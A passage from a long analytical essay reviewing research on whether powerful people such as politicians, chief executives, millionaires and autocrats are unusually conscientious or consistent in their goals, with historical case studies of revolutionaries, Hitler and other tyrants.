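Findings on top earners are also mixed. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a cognitive test for military service. Average ability rose with wages up to a fairly high wage, then levelled off at about 1 standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. But Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, found no plateau in similar Finnish data. Average ability rose faster near the top, and so did scores on a personality test that covered traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation. A later paper by Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at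 the very top* (2024), reported very similar results for Norway and Finland.

Nobody has explained why Sweden looks different. The middle half of Finnish scores spanned 0.9 standard deviations among top earners, compared with about 1.5 in the lower half of earners. If scores and earnings were jointly normal, the spread would be the same at every level of earnings, so this narrowing looks more like the result of a threshold or repeated selection, though a ceiling on test scores might explain some of it. These men were in the top 1 per cent for pay, which is much less extreme than being one in a million for power.

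### Risk-taking

Taking risks matters more as the number of competitors grows. In March's 1991 model, which Liu and Tsay also describe, competitors differ in their average performance and in how much it varies. When there are very many competitors, the winner is likely to be someone whose results vary a lot, even if their average is poor. If erratic people take the biggest gambles, there could be more of them at the top than the simple calculation predicts.

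Devoting one's life to a single goal is a gamble. A woman who wants only to be president, and gives up her law practice to try, will probably end up with less influence than if she had kept it. Suppose that a tenth of people are this single-minded, and that they have the same average power as everyone else, but with a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1. The correlation between single-mindedness and power is then zero, yet nearly four in five of the people who score more than 4 points above average would be single-minded. I know of no study that measures this difference in spread, so it's only a possibility. But it means that a weak correlation among students or employees doesn't rule out that rulers are very consistent.

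### Predictions for studies of real leaders

If the simple calculation is right, heads of government and others of similar rank should average between the 68th and 92nd percentiles of the public in goal consistency, with a substantial minority below the 50th. Accurate measurements of 40 leaders would be enough to test this, because their average would have a standard error of about 0.16 standard deviations, small enough to distinguish the top row of the first table from the bottom one. But researchers would have to compare the leaders with ordinary people of their time, since comparing presidents with one another shows only which presidents were more consistent.

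Comparing several levels of power would help distinguish between the explanations. If consistency and power are jointly normal, average consistency should keep rising from local councillors to legislators to heads of government. It should level off if people need only a minimum level of consistency, and fall if the highest positions depend mainly on lasting, long-tailed luck or on qualities that conflict with consistency. If consistency varied less at each higher level, that would suggest repeated selection or a threshold.

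The order of a leader's successes and failures may also help predict how consistent they are. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) argues that when early success makes later success more likely, succeeding after an early failure can be a sign of higher quality than succeeding from the start. If consistency is part of that quality, rulers who lost their first elections or spent years in exile should be more consistent, on average, than those who rose without a setback.

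## Personality studies of politicians, executives and the very rich

People in high positions tend to describe themselves as more conscientious than the public. But among people who are already successful politicians or executives, conscientiousness doesn't reliably predict who rises further, and experts don't rate leaders with autocratic tendencies as more conscientious than other candidates. Near the top of companies, the persistence part of conscientiousness seems to be associated with becoming chief executive, while the part that involves liking order and detail is associated with other jobs. Hardly any studies have measured whether powerful people keep the same goals for longer than others do.

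### Expert ratings of autocratic leaders

Presidents rarely complete personality questionnaires, so most researchers ask other people to rate them. *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025) found 40 studies of traits such as narcissism in real politicians. Outside raters supplied the data in 80 per cent of these studies, and politicians took part in only seven.

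Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, studied 157 candidates in 81 elections around the world between 2016 and 2019. They compared 14 right-wing leaders whom political and media observers commonly describe as autocrats, including Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Viktor Orbán and Narendra Modi, with the other 143 candidates. All 14 came to power through elections. Nai and Toros limited this group to leaders who had won national power, but the comparison group included many losing candidates, so any difference between the groups could reflect success as well as autocratic tendencies.

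The raters were more than 1,800 scholars who specialised in elections or political communication, and 77 per cent of them worked in the country whose election they were judging. About one in five invited scholars took part, and an average of 6.3 rated each candidate. They used a very short questionnaire with two statements for each trait. In the standard version, the statements for conscientiousness are "dependable, self-disciplined" and "disorganized, careless".

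| Trait (0–4 scale) | Autocrats | Other candidates | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 1.17 | 1.79 | −0.88 |
| Emotional stability | 1.60 | 2.26 | −0.83 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.44 | 2.68 | −0.38 |
| Openness | 1.93 | 1.97 | −0.06 |
| Extraversion | 2.74 | 2.37 | 0.52 |
| Machiavellianism (manipulativeness) | 2.83 | 2.18 | 0.88 |
| Narcissism (grandiosity, wanting admiration) | 3.39 | 2.77 | 1.01 |
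| Psychopathy (callousness, impulsiveness) | 3.05 | 2.15 | 1.18 |

Nai and Toros give smaller standardised differences, such as 0.22 for conscientiousness, because they used a shortcut that works only for groups of equal size. The last column instead allows for the very unequal groups. For conscientiousness, where their test statistic t was 1.34, this gives

d = t × √(1/14 + 1/143) = 1.34 × 0.28 ≈ 0.38.

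The researchers had expected autocrats to be more conscientious than other candidates, because members of the public with authoritarian views tend to be. The autocrats scored lower instead, though chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 18 times in 100. With only 14 autocrats, this doesn't show that the two groups are equally conscientious, since the data are compatible with anything from autocrats scoring about 0.9 standard deviations lower to their scoring slightly higher. A comparison of this size would detect a true gap of half a standard deviation less than half the time.

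Much of the gap also comes from Trump, whose conscientiousness score of 0.67 was the lowest of all 157 candidates and about three standard deviations below their average. The other 13 autocrats averaged 2.58, only 0.10 below the comparison group. Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, had the highest score, 3.80. Trump and Merkel both led large countries for years, so winning high office clearly does not require a reputation for being organised and dependable.

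### Can experts judge a leader's personality?

Experts may rate leaders they dislike more harshly. The raters leaned slightly left, averaging 4.39 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), and all 14 autocrats were on the right. When Nai and Toros compared the autocrats only with other right-wing candidates, the gap in psychopathy shrank from 0.90 to 0.50 points. The gap may have shrunk because right-wing candidates really do resemble the autocrats more than left-wing ones do, but political bias would produce the same pattern.

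Raters also seem to form one general impression of a candidate that influences how they rate each trait. A single dimension accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in the ratings, with agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability at one end and the three dark traits at the other. A scholar who thinks a leader is cruel may therefore also rate that leader as careless.

Hindsight is a worse problem for studying what brings people to power. The experts already knew who had won the election when they gave their ratings, and many had watched the leader govern for years. A president who has just been re-elected may seem disciplined partly because the campaign succeeded. Years in office may also have changed the leader, as promotion seems to change managers slightly, so the ratings can't show what these people were like while they were rising to power.

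Even accurate answers to the two statements would be weak evidence of lasting goals. Ruth, the councillor who has wanted to be mayor since she was nineteen, might well seem disorganised. According to the University of Amsterdam, Putin scored relatively high on strategic planning. This is closer to goal pursuit than tidiness is, but someone can plan carefully without always having the same aim.

### Conscientiousness and votes

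*The Electoral Success of Angels and Demons* (Nai, 2019) reports evidence more favourable to conscientiousness, using the same kind of expert ratings for 122 candidates in 55 national elections. Each extra point of conscientiousness was associated with about 5.7 percentage points more of the vote, after allowing for incumbency, ideology, campaign tone and other traits. The standard deviation among candidates was 0.67, so a candidate one standard deviation above average would be expected to get nearly 4 percentage points more, compared with about 10 for being the incumbent.

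Candidates who were more extraverted got fewer votes, although extraversion helps people become leaders in small groups and in business. Nai suggests that voters may see very outgoing candidates as not serious enough. Conscientiousness was a bigger advantage for candidates further to the right.

These experts typically received their questionnaire a day or two after the election, so the votes may have influenced their ratings. Nai found no clear difference between winners and losers in the link between personality and votes, but this is only slightly reassuring. If every extra percentage point of the vote made a candidate look a little more competent, the link would be the same in both groups even if conscientiousness had no effect on votes.

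Nai also tested the theory that voters might reward a clear public image, but candidates did no better when experts agreed about their personality. This need not conflict with the experiments by Wu and colleagues, in which people preferred to give power to those who kept to their goals, because experts can agree that a candidate is erratic. In the later study with Toros, experts agreed most about Trump, whom they rated lowest for conscientiousness.

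Students also agreed closely with the experts. When 275 students in Amsterdam rated Trump, their ratings correlated 0.97 with the experts' ratings, and 200 students' ratings of Merkel correlated 0.89. This agreement suggests that the questionnaire measures a leader's public reputation well, but it doesn't show that the reputation is accurate, because the students and the experts had seen much the same news.

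*Nice guys finish last* (Joly, Soroka and Loewen, 2018) describes a study from 2000 in which raters, mostly biographers, assessed every American president. They rated the presidents as more extraverted, less open and less agreeable than the general population. Biographers know their subjects better than election scholars do, but they also know how the presidencies turned out, which may have influenced their ratings. Conscientiousness is not among the differences listed, even though presidents are among the most powerful people in any of this research. It may have mattered more once they were in office, because Nai and Toros cite the same study as finding that more conscientious presidents ranked higher in "presidential greatness".

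### How politicians describe themselves

Politicians know things about themselves that experts can't observe, such as how often they give up on a plan before announcing it. In a survey that Nai and Toros cite, Danish members of parliament described themselves as more conscientious, extraverted and open than the average voter. Schumacher and Zettler (2019) found much the same in *House of Cards or West Wing?*, which compared 239 candidates for the Danish parliament with ordinary citizens.

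The candidates also rated themselves much higher than citizens did on honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness and modesty. In the expert ratings, by contrast, narcissism had the highest average of all eight traits. This difference may arise because Danish politicians are unusually honest or because the experts are unusually cynical. But if the candidates overstated their honesty, they could easily have overstated their self-discipline too, since it is just as obvious which answer sounds better.

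Comparing politicians with one another reduces this problem, as long as successful and unsuccessful ones flatter themselves about equally. Joly and colleagues interviewed 272 members of Belgium's national and regional parliaments, of whom 232 completed a ten-statement personality questionnaire. They also looked at each politician's share of their party's votes in the district, their years in parliament, and whether they had ever held a top post such as minister, speaker or party leader.

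| Measure of success | One point more agreeable | One point more conscientious |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the party's votes | 1.5 percentage points lower | 0.1 percentage points lower |
| Time in parliament | 1.1 years shorter | No difference |
| Odds of having held a top post | 29% lower | 12% lower |

The traits are measured on a seven-point scale, and the comparisons control for age and the other Big Five traits. None of the estimates for conscientiousness differs significantly from zero. The estimates for agreeableness are more consistent, but only the one for time in parliament is statistically significant. The 53 politicians who had held a top post also described themselves as more open than the rest.

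One reason for the weak results may be that people who aren't fairly conscientious seldom get into parliament. Nai and Toros note that these Belgian politicians had particularly high conscientiousness scores. Suppose that the correlation between conscientiousness and success would be 0.2 if people of every kind sat in parliament, but that politicians vary only 70 per cent as much as the public does. The correlation among them would then be about 0.14. If the short questionnaire had a reliability of 0.6, researchers would on average observe a correlation of only

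0.14 × √0.6 ≈ 0.11.

A study of 232 people would miss a correlation that small more often than not. So the Belgian results don't prove that conscientiousness is useless in politics, but they do make it unlikely that the trait gives elected politicians a large advantage over one another.

The penalty for being agreeable isn't universal either. Flick Witzig and Vatter (2024), in *Kinder and gentler ministers in consensus democracies?*, examined the candidates for every vacancy in the Swiss government between 1982 and 2020 and found that the more agreeable ones did better. Parliament elects Swiss ministers, who govern jointly with people from rival parties, so being quarrelsome is an obvious drawback. If the effect of a trait can reverse between two small European democracies, either result might not apply to dictators.

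### Employers' assessments of chief executives

Companies have more to lose than academics do from misjudging a candidate, and they pay for much more thorough assessments. *Are CEOs Different?* (Kaplan and Sorensen, 2017) analysed 2,603 assessments by ghSMART, a consulting firm that charges at least $20,000 for each. An interviewer spends four hours asking the candidate for specific examples of what they did at every stage of life, starting in childhood. The interviewer then writes a report of 20 to 40 pages and grades the candidate on 30 characteristics, including persistence. About a third of the candidates were being considered for chief executive, and most of the others for different senior jobs.

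Candidates who got a high grade for one characteristic tended to get high grades for others, which makes it hard to isolate persistence. Kaplan and Sorensen therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions underlying many scores. They found four, which together accounted for about half of the variation:

| Dimension | Higher scores go with | Lower scores go with |
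|---|---|---|
| General ability | High grades on all 30 characteristics | Low grades on all 30 |
| Execution | Persistence, speed, efficiency, aggressiveness | Respect, listening, teamwork, openness to criticism |
| Charisma | Enthusiasm, persuasion, aggressiveness | Analytical skill, organisation, attention to detail |
| Strategy | Strategic vision, brainpower, creativity | Attention to detail, organisation, holding people accountable |

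Candidates for chief executive scored higher than average on all four dimensions, while candidates for chief financial officer had the opposite profile. These results bear on goal consistency because they seem to divide conscientiousness between the two roles, with persistence typical of chief executives and organisation and attention to detail typical of finance chiefs. A questionnaire that combines these qualities into one score could miss both patterns, because a future chief executive's persistence would offset weaker organisation.

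Kaplan and Sorensen also followed people who had been candidates for other jobs, about 10 per cent of whom later became chief executives somewhere. Candidates who scored one standard deviation higher for execution were 16.5 per cent more likely to do so, which means a chance of about 12 per cent rather than 10. This is some of the best evidence that persistence helps people reach top jobs, because the interviewers graded the candidates before they were promoted, and ghSMART wasn't involved in the promotions.

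But the execution score also measures speed and aggressiveness, so persistence may not be what matters. Kaplan and Sorensen had research assistants read the reports and judge, among other things, whether each candidate seemed nice, good at sales or willing to take risks. Once the analysis included these judgements, execution no longer had a statistically reliable link with becoming chief executive. Candidates who seemed nice were less likely to get the job. The original result might therefore reflect toughness more than persistence.

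Execution skills helped distinguish candidates for chief executive from other managers, but boards seemed to favour interpersonal skills when choosing among those candidates. Candidates with stronger interpersonal skills relative to execution were more likely to get the job, by about 18 per cent for each standard deviation. Kaplan and Sorensen suspect that boards overvalue likeability, since the two had earlier found that executives with stronger execution skills were more successful in the job.

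The typical profile can also change within a few years. In *Have CEOs Changed?*, Decressin, Kaplan and Sorensen (2024) analysed more than 4,900 assessments and found that candidates for chief executive after the 2008 financial crisis were more execution-oriented, less charismatic and lower in general ability than earlier candidates. Companies in difficulty may look for different people, or different people may apply. Either way, a description of chief executives in one decade may not fit those in the next.

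Other studies of executives disagree about conscientiousness, probably because some compare executives with their staff and others compare executives with one another. Kaplan and Sorensen describe a study of 138 chief executives and almost 8,000 other employees of British companies, in which the chief executives described themselves as clearly more conscientious, less neurotic and somewhat more agreeable than the staff. Joly and colleagues cite a study of 1,885 American and 1,871 European executives in which conscientiousness was unrelated to salary or promotion, although more conscientious executives were more focused on their work.

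### What Swedish bosses were like at eighteen

Military records avoid the problems of flattery and hindsight. Sweden used to test nearly all young men for military service at about 18, long before any of them ran a company. Adams and colleagues linked the results for 1.3 million men to their later careers, and about 26,000 had become chief executives of companies of various sizes. The military measured each man's cognitive ability and height, and a psychologist interviewed him to grade his "noncognitive ability", which combined qualities such as persistence, emotional stability, initiative, social skills and willingness to take responsibility.

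Chief executives differed most from other highly skilled professionals of similar education, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers, in noncognitive ability. Psychologists had given the men a single grade for this ability when they were teenagers, so the difference may reflect persistence, but it could equally reflect confidence or social ease.

On the three traits combined, the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5 per cent of the population. Of 1.3 million men, 65,000 were in the top 5 per cent, and almost none of them ran a large company. In an earlier version of the study, Adams and colleagues noted that the same chief executives were in the top 0.2 per cent for pay. The traits explained less than a quarter of the gap between their pay and the population's.

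The Swedish data are the strongest evidence in this area that people at the top were already unusual before they had any power, though the difference appears moderate. However, the records cover only men, and running even a large company gives a person much less power than running a country.

### Entrepreneurs and millionaires

Founders don't need a board to choose them, so they might be less conventional than other chief executives. In *Smart and Illicit* (2017), the economists Ross Levine and Yona Rubinstein used American surveys to study self-employed people, counting as entrepreneurs only those who had incorporated their businesses. As teenagers, the future entrepreneurs had scored higher on aptitude tests and had more self-esteem, but had also done more illicit things, such as skipping school or shoplifting. The combination of ability and rule-breaking predicted both who became an entrepreneur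 and who earned more from it.

This seems to contradict the Dunedin study, in which children with poor self-control grew up to have less money. One possible explanation is that breaking rules isn't always a failure of self-control. A clever girl who skips school to sell clothes at a market may be pursuing her own goal more steadily than classmates who attend because they have to. Rule-breaking may also be harmful on average but useful to the minority able enough to profit from it. Levine and Rubinstein didn't measure how long their entrepreneurs had kept the same aims, so their results are mainly evidence against dutifulness as a path to success. Also, most incorporated businesses are small and give their owners little power.

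The personality of very rich people is hard to study because few of them appear in ordinary surveys. *The rich are different* (Leckelt et al., 2019) compared 130 Germans who had at least €1 million in financial assets with about 23,000 people from a nationally representative survey. The millionaires described themselves as more emotionally stable, extraverted, open and conscientious than the public, but also less agreeable and more narcissistic. A follow-up study in 2022 found that this type of profile was more pronounced among self-made millionaires than among those who had inherited their wealth.

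Heirs are a useful comparison because they are rich too. If wealth alone made people feel calm and well organised, heirs should show the profile just as strongly. The comparison doesn't settle whether the personality or the fortune came first, since building a fortune could change a person in ways that inheriting one doesn't. A German with €1 million might be a retired dentist with a good pension, who has far less wealth and influence than a billionaire.

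### Where conscientiousness is higher and where it isn't

The results look contradictory until one asks whom the researchers compared with whom.

| People studied | Compared with | Who judged them | Their conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish parliamentary candidates | Citizens | Themselves | Higher |
| British chief executives | Other employees | Themselves | Higher |
| German millionaires | The public | Themselves | Higher |
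| Candidates with more votes | Candidates with fewer votes | Experts | Higher |
| Belgian politicians with top posts | Other Belgian politicians | Themselves | No clear difference |
| Autocratic leaders | Other candidates | Experts | No clear difference, perhaps lower |
| Candidates for chief executive | Candidates for other top jobs | Professional interviewers | More persistent, less focused on order and detail |

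Successful people usually score higher than the public, but the advantage mostly disappears when researchers compare them with others who are nearly as successful. Either a minimum requirement or repeated selection could produce this pattern.

Self-flattery could also explain at least part of the difference. In all three comparisons with the public or ordinary staff, the successful people described themselves, and people with high opinions of themselves may be more likely to seek high positions. The Swedish interviews suggest that self-flattery isn't the whole explanation, because psychologists made those judgements decades earlier. But the psychologists graded a mixture of qualities rather than conscientiousness alone.

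These studies cannot test the earlier prediction that the most powerful people are about 0.5 to 1.4 standard deviations more consistent than average. Experts gave the 157 candidates in Nai and Toros's study an average of 2.66 out of 4 for conscientiousness, but they did not rate ordinary people on the same scale. They might have given a typical person 2.2 or 3.1, so the candidates' average could be above or below the norm. Having each expert also rate a few colleagues or relatives would provide a rough baseline.

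Even a reliable difference in conscientiousness would imply a smaller difference in the stability of people's goals. In the research on grit, conscientiousness correlated 0.61 with consistency of interest. If chief executives were half a standard deviation more conscientious than the public, and nothing else about them affected how often they changed their interests, they would be about 0.3 standard deviations higher in consistency of interest. Some studies measured persistence, which is closer to goal consistency, but they combined it with aggressiveness, confidence or social skill.

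The best unused evidence may be in ghSMART's files. Its interviewers have asked thousands of executives about every stage of their lives, and the reports are in effect short biographies. Readers who don't know how each career turned out could record what the person seemed to want at 20, 30 and 40. Researchers could then check whether those who wanted the same thing throughout were more likely to become chief executives. The evidence would still come from the executives' own accounts, and candidates for a top job have a reason to make their lives sound more purposeful than they were.

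## Historical studies of people who seized power

There is little questionnaire data on people who took power by revolution, conquest or the destruction of a democracy, but many of them left letters, speeches and books from before their victory. Some seem to have held a few broad aims for decades while improvising nearly everything else. Revolutionaries who stayed in power tended to argue less single-mindedly once they had won. The evidence covers few people, though, and historians mostly chose them because they had succeeded.

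### Scoring the writings of revolutionaries

In 1976 the psychologists Peter Suedfeld and Dennis Rank compared what revolutionary leaders wrote before and after taking power. They scored the texts for integrative complexity, which has two parts. Differentiation means recognising more than one legitimate view of a question, and integration means seeing how those views are connected. Suedfeld (2010), in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology*, gives sample passages on whether people should have to retire at 65, shortened here:

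| Score | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepts one view and rejects the others | The old must make way for the young, and people who value their experience are wrong |
| 3 | Accepts two views without connecting them | The young bring new ideas, but the old have hard-won knowledge |
| 5 | Combines the views | The young can develop technology and the old can help plan its use, so the country must employ both |
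| 7 | Explains the connection with a general principle | A society that prizes productivity treats the old as useless, and they may then use their wealth against the young, so a civilised community has to share fairly |

Scores of 2, 4 and 6 are for passages that fall between the odd-numbered levels. To limit bias, scorers work on shuffled paragraphs, with names and dates removed where possible. Researchers usually average the scores of at least five paragraphs for each person and period. The score depends on how someone argues, not on what they want, so a defence of a massacre could score higher than a defence of free school milk.

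Suedfeld and Rank studied 19 leaders of victorious revolutions, including George Washington and Fidel Castro. They counted leaders as successful if they kept high office until they retired voluntarily or died naturally. The successful leaders generally moved from simple to more complex writing after the takeover. According to *Why We Get Oversimplification During the Campaigns* (2008), a blog post excerpting a Washington Post article by Shankar Vedantam, leaders usually failed if their writing was complex from the start or did not quickly become more complex after victory.

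This is better evidence about keeping power than about gaining it. All 19 leaders were on the winning side, so even the "failures" had helped to overthrow a government. The sample is also small, and leaders of the same revolution are not really independent cases. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a leader whose rivals are closing in may write more simply under the strain. Losing power would then explain the low score.

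Strain can have this effect. *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) reports that the average integrative complexity score of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee's writings fell from 4.60 around the battle of Antietam to 1.50 around Spotsylvania, as his army weakened. The score rose to a new high as soon as he decided to surrender.

### What simple thinking has to do with consistent goals

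Morrison (2023) lists steadfastness, decisiveness and closed-mindedness among the correlates of low complexity. Simple thinking is different from goal consistency, despite the link to steadfastness, because a rebel could write very simply about a new enemy every month.

The closest connection is with conflict between goals. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who did much of the later research, found that people reason in more complex ways when two things they value are hard to combine. Before the American Civil War, for example, moderates who opposed slavery but wanted to preserve the Union reasoned in more complex ways than radical abolitionists or supporters of slavery. The abolitionists had one overriding aim, so they had less need to weigh it against others.

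Victory creates such conflicts. A rebel who promised land to the peasants may still want to give it to them after taking the capital, but now has to worry that breaking up the estates will cut the harvest. His writing becomes more complex even though his goal is the same, so the shift that Suedfeld and Rank found doesn't show that successful revolutionaries abandoned their aims. It suggests that having few competing goals may help in the struggle for power, and that rulers who keep acting as if they had only one goal are more likely to lose power.

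Suedfeld and colleagues note that habitually complex thinkers also tend to be lower in conscientiousness and higher in power motivation. If complex thinking helps rulers survive, a questionnaire about being organised and dutiful could therefore fail to measure part of what keeps them in office.

### Later tests on elected leaders

Tetlock looked for the same pattern in American presidents from William McKinley to Gerald Ford. Scientific American's *Your Favorite Candidate Speaks Simplistically. That's OK. For Now* reports that every one except Herbert Hoover used more complex speech after the election than during the campaign. When incumbents ran again, they returned to simple speech. They had not forgotten what they had learned in office, so they probably simplified their speech to win votes.

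A study of State of the Union addresses by 41 presidents supports this interpretation. The addresses were more complex in the first three years of a presidency, and their complexity dropped sharply in the fourth, as the next election approached. Presidents whose complexity dropped more were more likely to be re-elected. In Canada, members of parliament from the governing party gave more complex speeches than opposition members did, but their speeches became more complex as an election drew near and less complex only once the campaign had begun.

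The pattern has exceptions. NBC New York reports that the psychologist Lucian Gideon Conway used a computer version of the scoring and found that Republican presidents have increasingly become less complex after taking office.

If leaders simplify only for an audience, their private letters should be more complex than their speeches. Suedfeld and colleagues count two studies that found this difference and three that did not, including the original study of revolutionaries. Revolutionaries may therefore have thought as simply as they spoke, although people who expect to be famous may write even their private letters with future readers in mind.

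Simple thinking does not reliably lead to victory. In *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence*, Morrison analysed texts by American, British and Russian heads of government from three centuries. Leaders with lower complexity relied more on violence in international crises and suffered more deaths, but complexity had no statistically significant link with how successfully the crises ended. A simple thinker can still beat a complex one, as at the Munich conference of 1938, where Adolf Hitler outmanoeuvred the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, whose reasoning was considerably more complex.

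### Did Hitler follow a programme?

Historians have argued for decades about whether the Munich Agreement was one step in a plan Hitler had held since the 1920s or an opportunity he took as it arose. Their dispute is perhaps the most thorough examination of any powerful person's goal consistency.

Hugh Trevor-Roper, Andreas Hillgruber and Eberhard Jäckel all argued that Hitler had a programme. In *Hitler's Weltanschauung* (1969), Jäckel identified two central aims, conquering territory in the east and removing the Jews. Hitler had written in a letter of September 1919 that the final aim must be the removal of the Jews altogether. In *Mein Kampf*, written in the mid-1920s, he called for Germany to take "living space" from Russia, with Britain and Italy as allies. He repeated the territorial aim in a second book in 1928, which he never published, so the aim was not just propaganda. In February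 1933, four days after becoming chancellor, he told senior officers that the best use of Germany's regained strength was probably to conquer living space in the east. German troops invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

These documents are unusually good evidence because Hitler produced them before the events, so a biographer's hindsight can't have put the invasion into *Mein Kampf*. But historians can still choose the passages that came true. Hitler also planned on an alliance with Britain, but in 1939 he was at war with Britain and in a pact with the Soviet Union, roughly the reverse of what he had intended.

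A. J. P. Taylor made the best-known case that Hitler improvised in *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961). Taylor regarded Hitler's grand schemes as daydreams and his foreign policy as largely a matter of waiting for other governments to make mistakes. The annexation of Austria fits this account well. In March 1938 the Austrian chancellor suddenly called a referendum on independence, and the German army had to prepare an invasion within days. Hitler seems to have decided on full annexation only after crossing the border and seeing the cheering crowds in Linz.

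Both sides of the debate over whether Hitler followed a plan have used the record of a meeting in November 1937, at which he told his commanders that Germany must win more space by 1943–45 at the latest. He said he might move against Austria and Czechoslovakia sooner if France collapsed into civil war or went to war with Italy. Neither happened, but he moved against both countries the next year. The record is good evidence that he wanted to expand by force, though not that he had a timetable.

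The invasion of the Soviet Union is harder for Taylor's side to explain. Stalin was supplying Germany with grain and oil, and Britain was still undefeated, so a pure opportunist had good reasons to keep the pact. The short-term reason Hitler gave was that defeating Russia would destroy Britain's last hope of an ally. But German officials also planned to starve millions of people in the conquered territory and settle Germans there. These plans went far beyond putting pressure on Britain and closely resembled what Hitler had wanted in the 1920s.

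The second aim is more ambiguous. The regime spent the 1930s pressing Jews to emigrate, considered deporting them to Madagascar in 1940, and turned to systematic murder in 1941. Hans Mommsen and Martin Broszat attributed this escalation largely to competition between officials, who proposed more radical measures as earlier ones failed. Mommsen called Hitler a weak dictator in some respects. "Removal" could describe any of these policies, so the word is evidence of a lasting hatred but not of an intention to murder dating from 1919.

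Many historians have since described Hitler as pursuing fixed goals by opportunistic means. Alan Bullock's 1952 biography portrayed him as an opportunist who cared mainly about power, but Bullock later concluded that Hitler had been consistent in his aims and entirely opportunistic in his methods. Ian Kershaw also accepted that Hitler had lasting ideological goals, but argued that followers who guessed what he wanted did much to turn those goals into policy.

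If Jäckel is right, Hitler kept the same two goals for about twenty years and put them above nearly everything else, which would make his goals more stable than most people's. In Taylor's account, he was persistent, but his goals were little more specific than power and a stronger Germany, which many German politicians also wanted. In Bullock's later view, he resembles Ruth, the councillor who changes parties and policies but always wants to be mayor. Bullock's later view fits the evidence best because it can explain both the improvised annexation of Austria and the invasion of the Soviet Union, a useful trading partner.

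Even on that view, Hitler was not consistent in every sense. He had wanted to be an artist until the Vienna academy rejected him twice, and he entered politics only at 30. In the early 1920s he called himself a "drummer" for a greater leader to come, and he seems to have decided that he was that leader only around the time of his failed putsch in 1923. His two main goals also came into conflict during the war, when the regime murdered people whose labour its arms factories needed.

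### Tyrants who undermined themselves

Holding power may make people less consistent. In *Why Tyrants Go Too Far*, Glad (2002) used several ancient cases and the modern cases of Stalin, Hitler and Saddam Hussein to examine why some tyrants undermine themselves once in power. Glad's main explanation was malignant narcissism, which combines grandiosity and cruelty with very little conscience.

Briefly's *The Tyrant's Paradox*, a summary of an article on Glad's work, describes how deceit, intimidation and boundless confidence help a person seize power. Once that person is secure, the cruelty continues even where it has no political purpose, and the confidence turns into a poor grasp of reality. The tyrant then overreaches, as Hitler did when he declared war on the United States in December 1941 while still fighting Britain and the Soviet Union.

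If Glad is right, such people can pursue power effectively for decades and then act against their interest in keeping it. They would do so because their self-control had failed, or because they had come to want to feel all-powerful more than they wanted to stay in office.

But these leaders may always have been reckless and suspicious. Hitler's 1923 putsch was a reckless gamble that collapsed within a day. In his early twenties, Saddam joined a botched attempt to assassinate Iraq's prime minister in 1959. Stalin was having suspected enemies shot in 1918, during the civil war, long before his power was secure. Rosenthal observes that writers on such leaders often trace both their rise and their "seemingly inevitable" downfall to the same grandiosity. A lifelong trait can't explain why their behaviour changed unless something else changed too, such as the number of people able to say no to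 them.

Luck could also make a steady gambler look increasingly erratic. Suppose a leader keeps taking risks that each have an 80 per cent chance of paying off. The chance of winning five in a row is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

and the chance of winning ten in a row is about 0.11. Most people who gamble like this and lose early never become rulers, so the ones who do will have had good luck on the way up. If they go on taking the same risks, many will eventually lose badly, and it will look as if power had ruined their judgement. Hitler won his bets on the Rhineland, Austria, the Sudetenland and France before he lost the one on Russia.

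This doesn't explain everything Glad describes, since pointless cruelty is not a bet that failed. But it is hard to judge which cruelty was pointless. Stalin's purge of his officers in 1937–38 badly weakened the army, but it also removed people who might have overthrown him, and he died in office in 1953. The purge worked against him if his goal was a strong Soviet Union, but perhaps not if his goal was to stay in power.

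Glad also chose tyrants who had gone too far. Francisco Franco, by contrast, won a civil war in 1939, largely kept Spain out of the Second World War, and ruled until his death in 1975. The revolutionaries who stayed in power in Suedfeld and Rank's study seem to have become more aware of difficulties after they won. Saddam's integrative complexity varied with the fortunes of his invasion of Kuwait, which suggests that he was reacting to events, however badly, rather than steadily losing touch with them. The three modern cases make it plausible that unchecked power lets existing recklessness do more damage, but they are much weaker evidence that power creates recklessness. Experimenters have tried to find out whether it does by giving people small amounts of power.

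### Hindsight, missing failures and followers

In August 1932 Hitler turned down the post of vice-chancellor and held out for chancellor. His party lost two million votes in the election that November, and some of his colleagues thought he had missed his chance. In January 1933, conservatives who believed they could control him persuaded President Hindenburg to make him chancellor. His refusal now looks like patience in pursuit of a fixed aim, but if the conservatives had chosen another partner, biographers might call it the stubbornness that ended his career.

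Stubborn people who never gained power get much less attention. The French revolutionary Auguste Blanqui plotted against one government after another from the 1820s on, spent more than thirty years in prison, and never ruled. He was at least as single-minded as Lenin, but a study of successful revolutionaries would leave him out.

Large historical datasets can also leave out people who tried to rule and failed. Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza compiled a dataset that covers the leaders of 188 countries from 1875 to 2004 and records how each came to power. Researchers can use it to compare rulers who took office by different routes, but it doesn't include people who failed to take office. Leaders of failed coups would be a useful comparison group, especially if researchers relied on what those leaders wrote before the attempt.

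Followers and institutions make a leader's goals look more consistent. Kershaw took the phrase "working towards the Führer" from a Nazi official who told colleagues in 1934 to work out what Hitler would want and do it, without waiting for orders. When thousands of people do this, policy can stay steady even if the leader is idle or undecided. A party can also keep a goal in print after its leader has lost interest. The Nazis declared their 25-point programme unalterable in 1926. Within two years Hitler had reinterpreted its demand for the seizure of land without compensation, to avoid frightening farmers, but the printed text stayed the same.

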